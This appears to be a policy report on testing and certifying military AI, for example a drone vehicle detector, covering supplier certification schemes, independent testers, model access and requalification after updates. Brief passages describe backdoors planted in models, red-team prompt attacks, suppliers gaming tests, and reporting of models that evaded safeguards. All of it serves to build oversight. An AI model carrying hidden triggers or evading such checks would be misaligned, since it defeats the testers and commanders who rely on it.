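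The official estimates, from the Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), put the total cost for a small firm at up to $593,800 with an outside assessor and about $388,600 with self-assessment. If the two figures describe similar firms, roughly two-thirds of the cost comes from meeting the requirements, and the suspension does not reduce that part. Actual prices may be lower. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company says he was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any repairs.

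The shortage of assessors was easy to foresee. ExecutiveGov reports that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a record kept by a compliance vendor, lists 103 authorised assessment firms in March 2026, which had issued 1,074 certificates in total. To certify 80,000 contractors every three years, each firm would have to finish about five assessments a week. GAO (2026) found in March that the department had no plan for a shortage. The department could have issued waivers, but The Defense Post reported GAO's warning that relying on them could undermine the scheme's long-term viability.

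Some large contractors have kept the requirement for their suppliers. Secureframe describes a notice in which L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers that needed certification to prove they had it by 30 July 2026. The department's memorandum did not require such companies to drop their own demands. A survey by Redspin, which sells assessments and so has an interest in the result, found that 23.3% of main contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors and 39.5% were still deciding. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* gives no sample size for these figures.

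Without outside assessors, the main deterrent to a false self-assessment is the law on false claims, which the government is using. LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. Government assessors had scored its security at minus 170, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. In November two related aerospace firms, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, settled for $13 million over claims submitted between 2018 and 2024. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege a specific cyberattack or data breach. Because these cases were settled, no court ruled on the allegations, and the settlements came years after the payments, too late to protect the information.

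It is unknown whether CMMC has made suppliers more secure, because the department stopped it before most had faced an outside check. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security", describing compliance as a check at one point in time. She also complained that the scheme did not address the resilience of a manufacturing line. If the AI security rules under section 1513 build on this scheme, AI suppliers will come under a system that currently relies on suppliers vouching for their own security.

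### Cyber Essentials in the United Kingdom

Britain's Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, is much less demanding for suppliers. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user account controls and malware protection. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire and a certification body checks the answers. For the "Plus" version, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year. The Ministry of Defence has required the certificate since 2016 for contracts that involve its sensitive information.

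The evidence on its effect is encouraging but limited. In 2015 researchers at Lancaster University tested the five protections against a sample of 200 known vulnerabilities and found that they wholly or partly countered nearly all of them. That result is only weak evidence of protection against a skilled attacker who uses an unknown weakness. In the government's 2024 evaluation, most certified firms said they felt better protected, but firms that choose to get certified may already have been more careful.

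The basic fee is a few hundred pounds, depending on the size of the firm, although a small company may also have to replace computers that no longer receive updates. The fee is a tiny fraction of the American estimates, mainly because the scheme requires much less. The scheme has lasted more than a decade, which suggests that a ministry can keep a modest certificate in its contracts more easily than an ambitious one.

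### Airworthiness certificates

Airworthiness certification assesses the aircraft itself, whereas the two cybersecurity schemes assess the supplier. In the usual European military procedure, modelled on civil aviation, the manufacturer and the authority first agree which requirements the design must meet and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one, whether by analysis, inspection, ground test or flight test. The authority then reviews the evidence and issues a type certificate, which identifies the approved design and its limits, such as maximum weight. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate to show that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

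A design change is either minor or major. A design organisation approved by the authority can usually clear a minor change itself, but a major one goes to the authority. If another firm wants to add equipment, it can seek a supplemental type certificate for its modification. Such a certificate would suit many modernisation contracts.

Independence was built into the British system because of an accident in 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case, the written argument that it was safe, had missed the danger, and that many people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying separately from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. An assurance case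 for AI could fail in the same way if the reviewer shared the project team's confidence.

Regulators have not yet worked out how to certify machine learning on aircraft. Under civil rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Proving that by test flights alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore rely on backups and on tracing critical software to written requirements, but they can't trace a model's millions of parameters that way.

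In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for models that finish learning before approval, focusing on systems that assist or work with people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year also separates these models from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. Neither document was a complete certification standard. Japan's defence ministry has met the same problem with its planned combat drones.

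Solving this problem would still leave a gap for the vehicle detector. If the software only highlights trucks on an analyst's screen, the airworthiness authority needs to know that it can't interfere with the drone's flight, not whether it finds any trucks. If the model steers the drone, the authority would have to examine the model too.

### What carries over to AI

CMMC shows the risk of phasing in a requirement by date. The department began with the cheap checks and left the expensive ones until later, so it could cancel the most important part before most suppliers had gone through it. Firms that had paid for an outside assessment then lost their advantage in the department's tenders. A ministry introducing AI certificates could start with the few highest-risk uses and require full testing for those from the first day. It would learn from real cases, and far fewer suppliers would need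 a tester at once.

Before it announces a date, the ministry should also compare the expected number of tests with laboratory capacity. A supplier needs one Level 2 assessment every three years, however many contracts it holds, but a detector that it materially changes every three months could need 12 rounds of testing in that time.

Risk tiers can be carried over to military AI only if ministries change what the tiers measure. CMMC sorts firms by the information they hold, so a company that makes brackets from sensitive drawings may need a higher level than one whose AI helps choose targets but handles little protected data. Britain's JSP 936 ratings are a better basis because they reflect the harm a use of AI could cause.

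Each tier also needs clear boundaries. Small contractors told the November hearing that unclear marking of sensitive information had forced them to secure far more than necessary, and suppliers' groups complained that main contractors imposed requirements on subcontractors that would never see such information. If a ministry required a certificate for any "AI-enabled" system without defining the term, a firm that supplies a drone's battery could need one too.

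The false-claims cases are a good model for penalising suppliers that knowingly misstate facts. A firm that hides failed tests, or trains its detector on the test footage, is like a contractor that knowingly reports a false security score.

### A defence layer on civilian certificates

CSIS proposes that Britain build its defence certificate on top of civilian AI assurance. The government's science and technology department is developing professional certification for people who check AI systems. An £11 million innovation fund and a £10.5 million measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory are meant to support the wider market. Once the certification scheme is running, a civilian certificate could count as prequalification for defence work, and the Defence AI Centre would then add requirements for the operational, legal and security conditions of military use. CSIS cites Cyber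 Essentials as the precedent.

The proposal would spare the ministry from building a separate assurance market, and companies with civilian customers from starting again for defence. It is strongest as a way to find assessors, because the ministry could accept a civilian assessor's basic competence and check only for security clearance and knowledge of military testing.

It is weaker as a way to certify products. A professional certificate shows that an assessor is qualified, and Cyber Essentials shows that a company has basic security. Neither shows how well a detector finds a truck under camouflage netting. A civilian certificate for the detector itself would have the same limits as the EU's civil documentation, so nearly all the tests that matter would fall in the defence layer. For a model with no civilian version, there might be no civilian certificate to build on.

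CSIS partly deals with this by asking the Defence AI Centre to publish minimum assurance thresholds for each of the five risk ratings. The thresholds should come first, because assessors need criteria before they can certify a product. They would also be useful if the civilian scheme ran late.

CSIS also wants the ministry to buy testing directly from accredited firms, separately from the AI system. Under CMMC, the contractor hires and pays its own assessor, who may hope for repeat business. An assessor paid by the army would have less reason to overlook a detector's failures at dusk, but the army would have to pay for the testing before it knew whether the product was worth buying.

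## Who would do the testing, and would they have access to the model?

Someone has to carry out the vehicle detector's 54 test flights, score the footage and sign the result. The army could give that job to the supplier, the programme office that manages the purchase, a government test organisation outside the programme, or an accredited private laboratory. Goussac and Boulanin find that states' legal duties and policy commitments on military AI require buyers to be able to test suppliers' claims independently. A ministry that accepts this finding can't rely on the supplier alone.

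| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access to secrets | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Lowest, because it earns money from a pass | Knows the model best and the battlefield least | Has the model, but often not the army's footage | Can run thousands of trials overnight |
| Programme office | Low, because its officials answer for the schedule | Knows the mission, but may have few AI specialists | Has the footage; needs the supplier's consent to examine the model | Small, and busy with the purchase |
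| Government tester | High, if its budget and posts are safe | Experienced in field trials; AI skills vary | Has clearances and secure rooms; needs the same consent | Limited, and slow to grow |
| Private laboratory | Depends on who hires and pays it | Can recruit specialists | Needs clearances and the supplier's trust | Can grow, if it expects steady work |

The supplier will test its detector whatever the army decides, and the army should use the results. Failed runs are the most useful because they show an outside tester where to look, so the contract should require the supplier to hand them over along with the successful ones. The programme office can test the detector with working analysts on footage from the army's own drones, which a laboratory would struggle to arrange.

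Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked a laboratory's competence to run a particular kind of test. Criteria for testing AI are still immature, so accreditation would currently be better evidence that a laboratory keeps good records than that it can find the scenes that fool a detector. Secrecy is another obstacle. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of powerful models. He was promoting his own bill for such reviews, but the shortage of cybersecurity assessors suggests he is right about capacity.

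### When the supplier pays the laboratory

A laboratory that fails a product may lose the supplier's next job. Without falsifying anything, it can make a pass more likely by choosing routes where the trucks stand in the open, counting a doubtful alert as a hit, or discarding a flight for bad weather after seeing the result. The contract for the detector allows one miss in 54 flights, so reclassifying a single flight can turn a fail into a pass.

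A supplier could also hire several laboratories and show the army only the best result. A detector that finds just under 90% of trucks has about a 2.4% chance of passing the 54-flight test by luck. If the supplier pays four laboratories to run it, the chance that at least one reports a pass is about 9%, even if all four do the test honestly.

The army can prevent this by naming the laboratory in the contract and having it register each test before the first flight. The laboratory should send its results to the army and the supplier at the same time, and it shouldn't sell advice to a firm whose products it tests. Army analysts could also rescore a random sample of the footage.

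If the ministry pays for testing, as CSIS proposes for Britain, the laboratory no longer depends on the supplier for money. But if the programme office controls the payments, the laboratory depends on officials who also want the system to pass. A test organisation outside the programme should therefore choose the laboratory and control the budget, so it again matters whether governments have such an organisation with enough staff.

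### The American operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office oversees operational and live-fire testing and assesses the results, so it is the closest American example of an independent government tester.

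On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one senior executive. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November he defended a wider overhaul of purchasing on similar grounds: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

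GAO published its review of the cuts, GAO-26-108859, on 30 June 2026. It gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
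| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The usual figure for the office before the order is 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The table's lower total may leave out posts in units that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one of those units covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Cyber has regained almost all its posts, but land warfare, the area most likely to oversee an army's truck detector, has about a quarter of its former posts.

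The office's action officers, who assess individual weapon programmes, told GAO they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They pointed to a gap in electronic warfare, which matters for any drone whose video link an enemy can jam. They also said the loss of expertise made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

That warning is the opinion of staff who had just lost most of their colleagues, and Military Times notes that GAO confirmed no case of a fielded weapon with an undetected fault. Such a case would be hard to find, though, because an undetected fault would not appear in the test records. GAO has firmer evidence on working conditions. Stopping the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that manages the department's test data, disrupted the office's access to those data for about two months.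 The office also lost secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

Its list of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Not all of the drop was lost scrutiny, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided it no longer needed to watch others. The workload still rose, from about two listed programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four.

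Coverage is thinnest on the middle tier pathway, where the office oversaw 15 of about 110 efforts in February 2026. Action officers feared the services could use this pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee middle tier programmes, and whether the department needs its own store of test data. A certificate scheme would need such a store too, because an army can't compare a detector's new results with its old ones if a former contractor holds the only copy of the old data.

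In a letter of 12 August published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They wrote that the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts, and that by 31 July it had removed all the testing office's unclassified annual reports from the official website. The signatories oppose the reorganisation, but the department could easily rebut their claim about the reports if it were false. Allied ministries that buy American weapons have also lost a convenient public source on how those weapons performed.

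Any G7 state that makes a certificate depend on one government office could face the same problem. The law still required operational tests after May 2025, but most of the people who checked them were gone within months. A statute that requires testing should therefore also protect the tester's budget. Congress tried to do this in the fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but according to the lawmakers' letter, the department has not complied.

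### Buying test capacity

The department can also hire testers. Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* describes a standing agreement, run by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer with an Army contracting office, through which any federal agency can order AI test tools and services without a fee. The services include developing test tools, building them into an agency's systems and using them to test models. An army contracting officer could use the agreement to order an outside test of the vehicle detector, with the government as the customer. The officer would still have to check that the chosen firm has no stake in the detector or in a rival product.

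The Defense Intelligence Agency's January 2026 request is at an earlier stage. The agency asked industry how it could build a lasting test capability of its own, according to Intelligence Community News. It wanted measures that both engineers and the leaders who authorise systems could understand, and it planned to build on other agencies' work rather than duplicate it. It also expected some missions to need specialised tests. A request for information awards no contract, so this one shows that the agency saw a gap in its capacity, but not that anyone has filled it.

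Section 1533 provides for relying on assessments by other federal agencies but not by private laboratories, so a laboratory would work best under a government tester's supervision. For the vehicle detector, a central test office could approve the plan and hire a laboratory to fly the routes, while the programme office supplied drones and analysts. If the detector chose targets for a missile, the government tester should run the trials itself, because wrongly passing it would do much more harm and the work would involve more secrets.

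### What can a tester learn through an interface?

An army could demand a copy of a detector that runs on a drone's computer. But the owner of a large commercial model usually keeps the weights, decides when to update the model and sets the terms of use. Often a tester can only type in a prompt and read the answer.

Testers can learn a good deal just by querying the model. They can ask it to summarise 299 intelligence reports and count the summaries that contain an error. They can reword a question to see whether the answer changes, and record which tasks the model refuses. A red team can try to make it reveal information or ignore its instructions. These results could support a certificate for one bounded use, provided the army uses the same version of the model through the same interface.

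A tester who can reach the model only through an interface can't verify which version answered, because the supplier provides the version label. The supplier may also run filters or hidden instructions around the model, so the tester can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that the supplier could quickly change. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could store the test prompts, and the test set would then no longer be secret when it was reused.

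Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. If somebody has planted a fault that one prompt in a million triggers, a tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A red team with the model's weights can at least search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. It can also study the model's internal signals or retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

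| Access | What it adds | What the tester still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Interface on the supplier's servers | Error rates, refusals, attacks by prompt | The version, the filters and the secrecy of the test |
| Fixed copy on a government network | A checksum for the version, repeatable tests, private test data | Training data and planted faults |
| Weights | Stronger attacks, study of internal signals, retraining experiments | Where the training data came from |
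| Weights and training records | A check for test material in the training data | Whether the records are complete |

Even full access would not make a model transparent, because testers cannot yet reliably interpret its internal signals. For most purchases, the best compromise is probably a fixed copy on a government network, which keeps the version from changing and protects the test data without requiring the owner to hand over the weights for inspection. The ministry would need deeper access for uses where a planted fault could kill people.

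Giving the government early access to AI models remains voluntary in the United States. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to covered frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The reviews would check whether a model could help with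 cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, not how well it does military work such as summarising intelligence.

### The dispute between the department and Anthropic

Access also depends on the owner's terms of use. The department and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, have been in court over those terms since early 2026.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account from a petition it filed on 13 October. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, then insisted in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation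 Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports the department's position that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor can't dictate how it operates.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington, D.C. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that by June Hegseth had refused the company's request to reconsider.

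In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August and permanently blocked the designation under the first statute. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the government argued that Anthropic could keep back-door access to its models after deployment. Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than "any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model". She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, without giving it notice or a chance to correct their misunderstanding of the technology. She also noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its models, which made little sense if he feared sabotage. She accepted that the department may choose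 whichever vendor it likes.

In Washington, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might alter the model to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. On the majority's reading, the statute depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

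The two rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes. For now the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while the rest of the federal government may still buy it. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, arguing that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

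Testing could have narrowed part of this dispute. A laboratory can measure how often Claude refuses tasks that the contract covers by running several hundred of them through an interface and counting the refusals. Whether the owner can change the model after delivery depends on where the copy runs and who can replace it, and a fixed copy with a checksum would have addressed much of the department's stated fear. Neither measure could settle which uses a supplier may forbid. The buyer and supplier should negotiate that before signing, and a buyer who needs a forbidden use has to find another supplier.

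### The agreements of May 2026

Under agreements announced in May, eight companies are to deploy AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use". They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The wording is close to what the department had demanded from Anthropic, but it is unclear whether any of the eight kept restrictions of their own elsewhere in the agreements. It is also unclear whether the agreements give testers access to the weights, fix the version in use or require notice of updates.

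Running a model on a classified network should help testers in one respect, because their prompts don't have to pass through the developer's ordinary servers. But some of the eight firms are better known for chips and cloud hosting than for training models. If one firm hosts a model that another trained, the host may be able to give the army a fixed copy but know almost nothing about the training data, so the tester would need rights against both firms.

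Permission for every lawful use also goes far beyond the limited use a certificate can cover, so the department would have to set the limit itself by approving each use separately.

### What Senate bill S. 5601 would require

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026. In early October it was before the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill would give the department more information, mainly on security, about its largest AI suppliers.

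The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains which companies the bill covers. A company must hold or seek defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. The second condition includes firms that build products on another company's model, which matters because those firms often can't answer questions about the model.

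The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules. Suppliers would then have to report, with each bid, how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights from theft or tampering. They would also have to report known or suspected incidents such as sabotage and, according to Vincent, past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days. Suppliers would have to give notice of an acute national security risk within 72 hours, and of a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it material. The Secretary would have to tell the armed services committees about an acute risk within a week.

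IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* describes a letter to Hegseth in which Banks argued that a malicious insider could steal model weights or plant back doors in systems that forces use. An outside laboratory that could only query the model through an interface would be unlikely to find such a back door, so reports on who can access the weights would fill a gap in the evidence.

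The bill would not give a tester access to any model, and it sets no performance standard. The recertification is the supplier's own statement, so it has the same weakness as self-assessment in cybersecurity. Its 90-day cycle could also miss several updates, unless one caused an incident that the supplier had to report sooner. The bill would not cover the vehicle detector's supplier, which has a $5 million contract, unless its other defence AI work took it past $100 million. The army would therefore have to write any such reporting duties into the contract.

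## Does a certificate survive a software update or a platform upgrade?

A certificate covers one version of a system, so strictly it does not survive any change to that version. The evidence behind it may still apply, depending on what changed. Test flights of a vehicle detector remain valid evidence if the supplier only corrects a spelling mistake in the menu, but not if it retrains the model, because the army no longer uses the model that was tested.

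Retraining can change every parameter in a model at once, so nobody can list the abilities it affects and retest only those. For example, a supplier that retrains a detector with added dusk footage can make it worse in daylight. Some test evidence still holds because the detector runs on the same computer and analysts already know its display, but testers have to measure its success rate again.

Other changes also weaken the test evidence. A supplier may build its detector by taking a general image model, called a base model, and training it further on trucks. If the supplier switches to a new base model, the failures that testers found in the old one are a poor guide to where the new one will fail. A new camera leaves the model file untouched but changes every picture the model receives. After a move to a new theatre of operations, the certificate still holds for the old region but doesn't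 cover the new one.

### Sorting routine changes from material ones

The European Defence Agency noted in 2025 that full testing after every update would be too slow for military AI. CSIS therefore proposes that British defence contracts include a faster requalification route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating conditions. Changes to the model's architecture, operating conditions or risk profile would count as material and require full requalification.

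This sorts changes by type, which officials can check before any testing. But even a routine retraining can do serious damage, so an update should count as routine only if it is of a permitted type and also passes the tests for routine updates. The table applies that rule to the detector.

| Change | Class | Tests before a unit uses the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix; model file unchanged | Routine | Checksum; the detector gives identical answers on recorded footage |
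| Retraining on new footage from the same cameras and region | Routine, unless a test fails | Comparison with the certified version on recorded footage; trial on one aircraft |
| Compressing the model to fit a smaller computer | Material | Recorded footage and test flights on the new computer |
| New base model | Material | All tests, including an attack by a red team |
| New camera | Material | New recorded footage; test flights in every certified condition |
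| New theatre | Material | Test flights in the new region |
| Alerts now guide a weapon | Material | All tests against stricter thresholds, plus new approvals |

A system can also need retesting when its software has not changed. DoD requires its test planners to list in advance the measures they will re-evaluate if the threat changes or the system receives new sensors or data. Programme managers must also set the criteria that trigger operational testing after fielding. For example, if an enemy starts covering its trucks with a new kind of netting, the army may have to retest the system that detects them.

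### Methods for keeping the evidence current

The cheapest check on an update is a regression test, in which testers run the new version on a fixed set of old cases to see whether it has lost any abilities. Suppose a laboratory replays 1,000 recorded passes over trucks through the certified detector and the new one. They agree on 970. On the other 30, the new version finds 10 trucks that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the new version would do worse on 20 or more of the 30 only about 5% of the time. The laboratory therefore has fair evidence that recall has dropped by about one percentage point, a loss too small to detect with 54 test flights.

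The laboratory should always compare an updated version with the last fully certified one. If it compares each month's version with the previous month's and tolerates a loss of half a point each time, the detector could lose six points in a year without failing a test.

A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time, because a supplier that gets a result every month gradually learns what is in it. DoD requires the programme manager to appoint, with the testers, a "trusted agent" who helps maintain the test data. The army could add new footage every month and tell the supplier only whether it passed or failed.

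Under a change plan, the testing body approves a range of future updates along with the first version. The plan lists the permitted changes, the tests for each and the acceptable results. The supplier doesn't need a new approval to release an update that follows the plan. US law has allowed the regulator to approve such plans for medical devices since December 2022.

Monitoring can catch problems that the recorded footage doesn't contain. Because the detector can't report the trucks it misses, analysts might pick out 100 trucks by eye in a sample of each month's footage and check how many the detector found. The contract could require an investigation if it missed 12 or more. If true recall is still 95%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 0.4% of months. If recall has dropped to 85%, the check would trigger one in the first month about 84% of the time.

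In a staged release, one aircraft flies with the new version before the others. The new version can also run in the background while the crew uses the old one, so that a bad update harms nobody. Rollback means returning to an earlier version if the new one fails. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) requires testers to check under realistic conditions that rollback works. Rollback helps less if the army updated the detector because the enemy had changed its camouflage, since the old version will also miss trucks with the new camouflage.

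Expiry dates cover what the other methods miss. When a certificate lapses after twelve months, the system needs a full test even if every monthly result looked good.

### CSIS's retraining triggers and funded upkeep

Under the CSIS proposal, the Defence AI Centre would publish criteria, based on the five JSP 936 risk ratings, for separating routine updates from material changes. The programme's technical and assurance authority would approve the fast route for each contract whose supplier met the criteria. Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's main buying organisation, would then amend the contract.

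Contracts would also state in advance what triggers a decision on retraining and who makes it. A CSIS brief suggests four triggers: signs of drift in performance, incident reports from operators, significant changes in the operational environment and updates to British defence policy. These are meant to stop officials from putting the decision off. The brief gives no figures, so each contract would still need a threshold like the 12 misses in 100.

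Each organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer would decide on routine retraining and send material changes up the JSP 936 approval chain. These officers do not test AI systems, so they would need a technical adviser to tell them whether a fall in recall was real. An officer responsible for dozens of systems with monthly updates would have little time for each update.

All of this needs funding. CSIS wants every AI contract to fund monitoring, evaluation, retraining and updates throughout the system's service, and wants the ministry to ring-fence that budget when it awards the contract. Bidders would then compete on the price of upkeep. If the army waits until the detector starts missing trucks, it has to negotiate with the only firm that can retrain the detector. However, funding upkeep in advance commits the army to spending money on a product it may want to drop, so the contract should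 let it stop paying when it stops using the detector.

### The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September 2026, relies more on automatically checking every release than on sorting changes into classes. It applies to nearly all the department's software, regardless of cost, but covers software developed with research and prototyping funds only once it moves into acquisition or operational use.

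Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* describes an earlier draft that called the required record of models and datasets an "AI Bill of Materials", after the component lists that already accompany software. If a coding assistant turns out to have introduced a security flaw, officials can use the record to find the affected programs. The final wording concerns AI that helps write or test software, so it is unclear whether it also covers the footage a supplier used to train a detector. A contract should ask for a record of that footage separately.

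Another paragraph in the same part of the instruction is broader. For "each AI-enabled capability", officials must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. Read literally, this covers the vehicle detector and language models too, but a programme office could argue that it covers only coding tools because it appears under the heading "AI in Software Development". The paragraph sets no benchmark figures and doesn't require an outside body to check the results.

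The Department of War also wants testing and security checks to be "continuous activities, not final gates". Automated pipelines build, test and release the software, and operational testers must accept automated test results as evidence if the results are realistic enough. The instruction still requires the government to run periodic independent tests of cybersecurity, but not of how well a detector finds trucks.

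Continuous authorisation, which lets software keep its security approval through frequent releases, has a similar gap. The Department of Defense states in its software testing manual that the security process does not replace operational testing. Without that testing, a detector could keep its security approval through twelve updates while finding fewer trucks after each one.

According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the instruction requires contracts to give the department enough intellectual property and data rights to maintain and modify its software over the long term. An army with those rights could hire another firm to retrain the detector.

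### Monthly updates on an older aircraft

Suppose an air force has flown a crewed surveillance aircraft since the 1990s. A modernisation contract adds the detector, which takes video from the existing camera and highlights trucks on an operator's screen. The supplier updates the model every month. The first certificate lasts twelve months and covers use in daylight without snow. All the figures below are invented.

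| Check | Every month | After a material change |
|---|---|---|
| Version, checksum and list of new training data | Yes | Yes |
| Replay of 1,000 recorded passes | Yes | Yes, with new recordings if the camera or region is new |
| Run on a ground copy of the aircraft's mission computer | Yes | Yes |
| One week in the background on one aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| 54 test flights, with at most one miss | No; once a year at expiry | Yes |
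| Trials with operators who have not seen the footage | No; once a year at expiry | Yes |
| Attack by a red team | No | Yes, for a new base model or a new use |
| Review of the aircraft's existing approvals | Only to confirm that the update stays within agreed limits | Yes |

The April update passes every monthly check, and the whole fleet receives it. The July update fails the replay by the margin described earlier, so the fleet keeps the June version while the supplier looks for the cause. In October the air force replaces the camera, which is a material change, so the test flights and operator trials start over. Aircraft with the new camera fly without the detector until it passes.

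The air force pays for the monthly checks out of the ring-fenced upkeep budget, at $20,000 a month. In the United States, the Department of Defense manual already requires programme managers to budget for test tools, automation and the upkeep of test environments. For full requalification, whoever caused the change should pay. The air force chose the new camera, so it pays for the October requalification. If the supplier had switched to a new base model to cut its own costs, it would pay for requalification and for retesting any version that failed.

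At $10,000 a flight, 54 flights every month would cost about $6.5 million a year. One annual round, one material change and the monthly checks would cost about $1.3 million. The saving depends on the recorded footage resembling what the aircraft's cameras now capture, so the monthly check on live footage has to continue.

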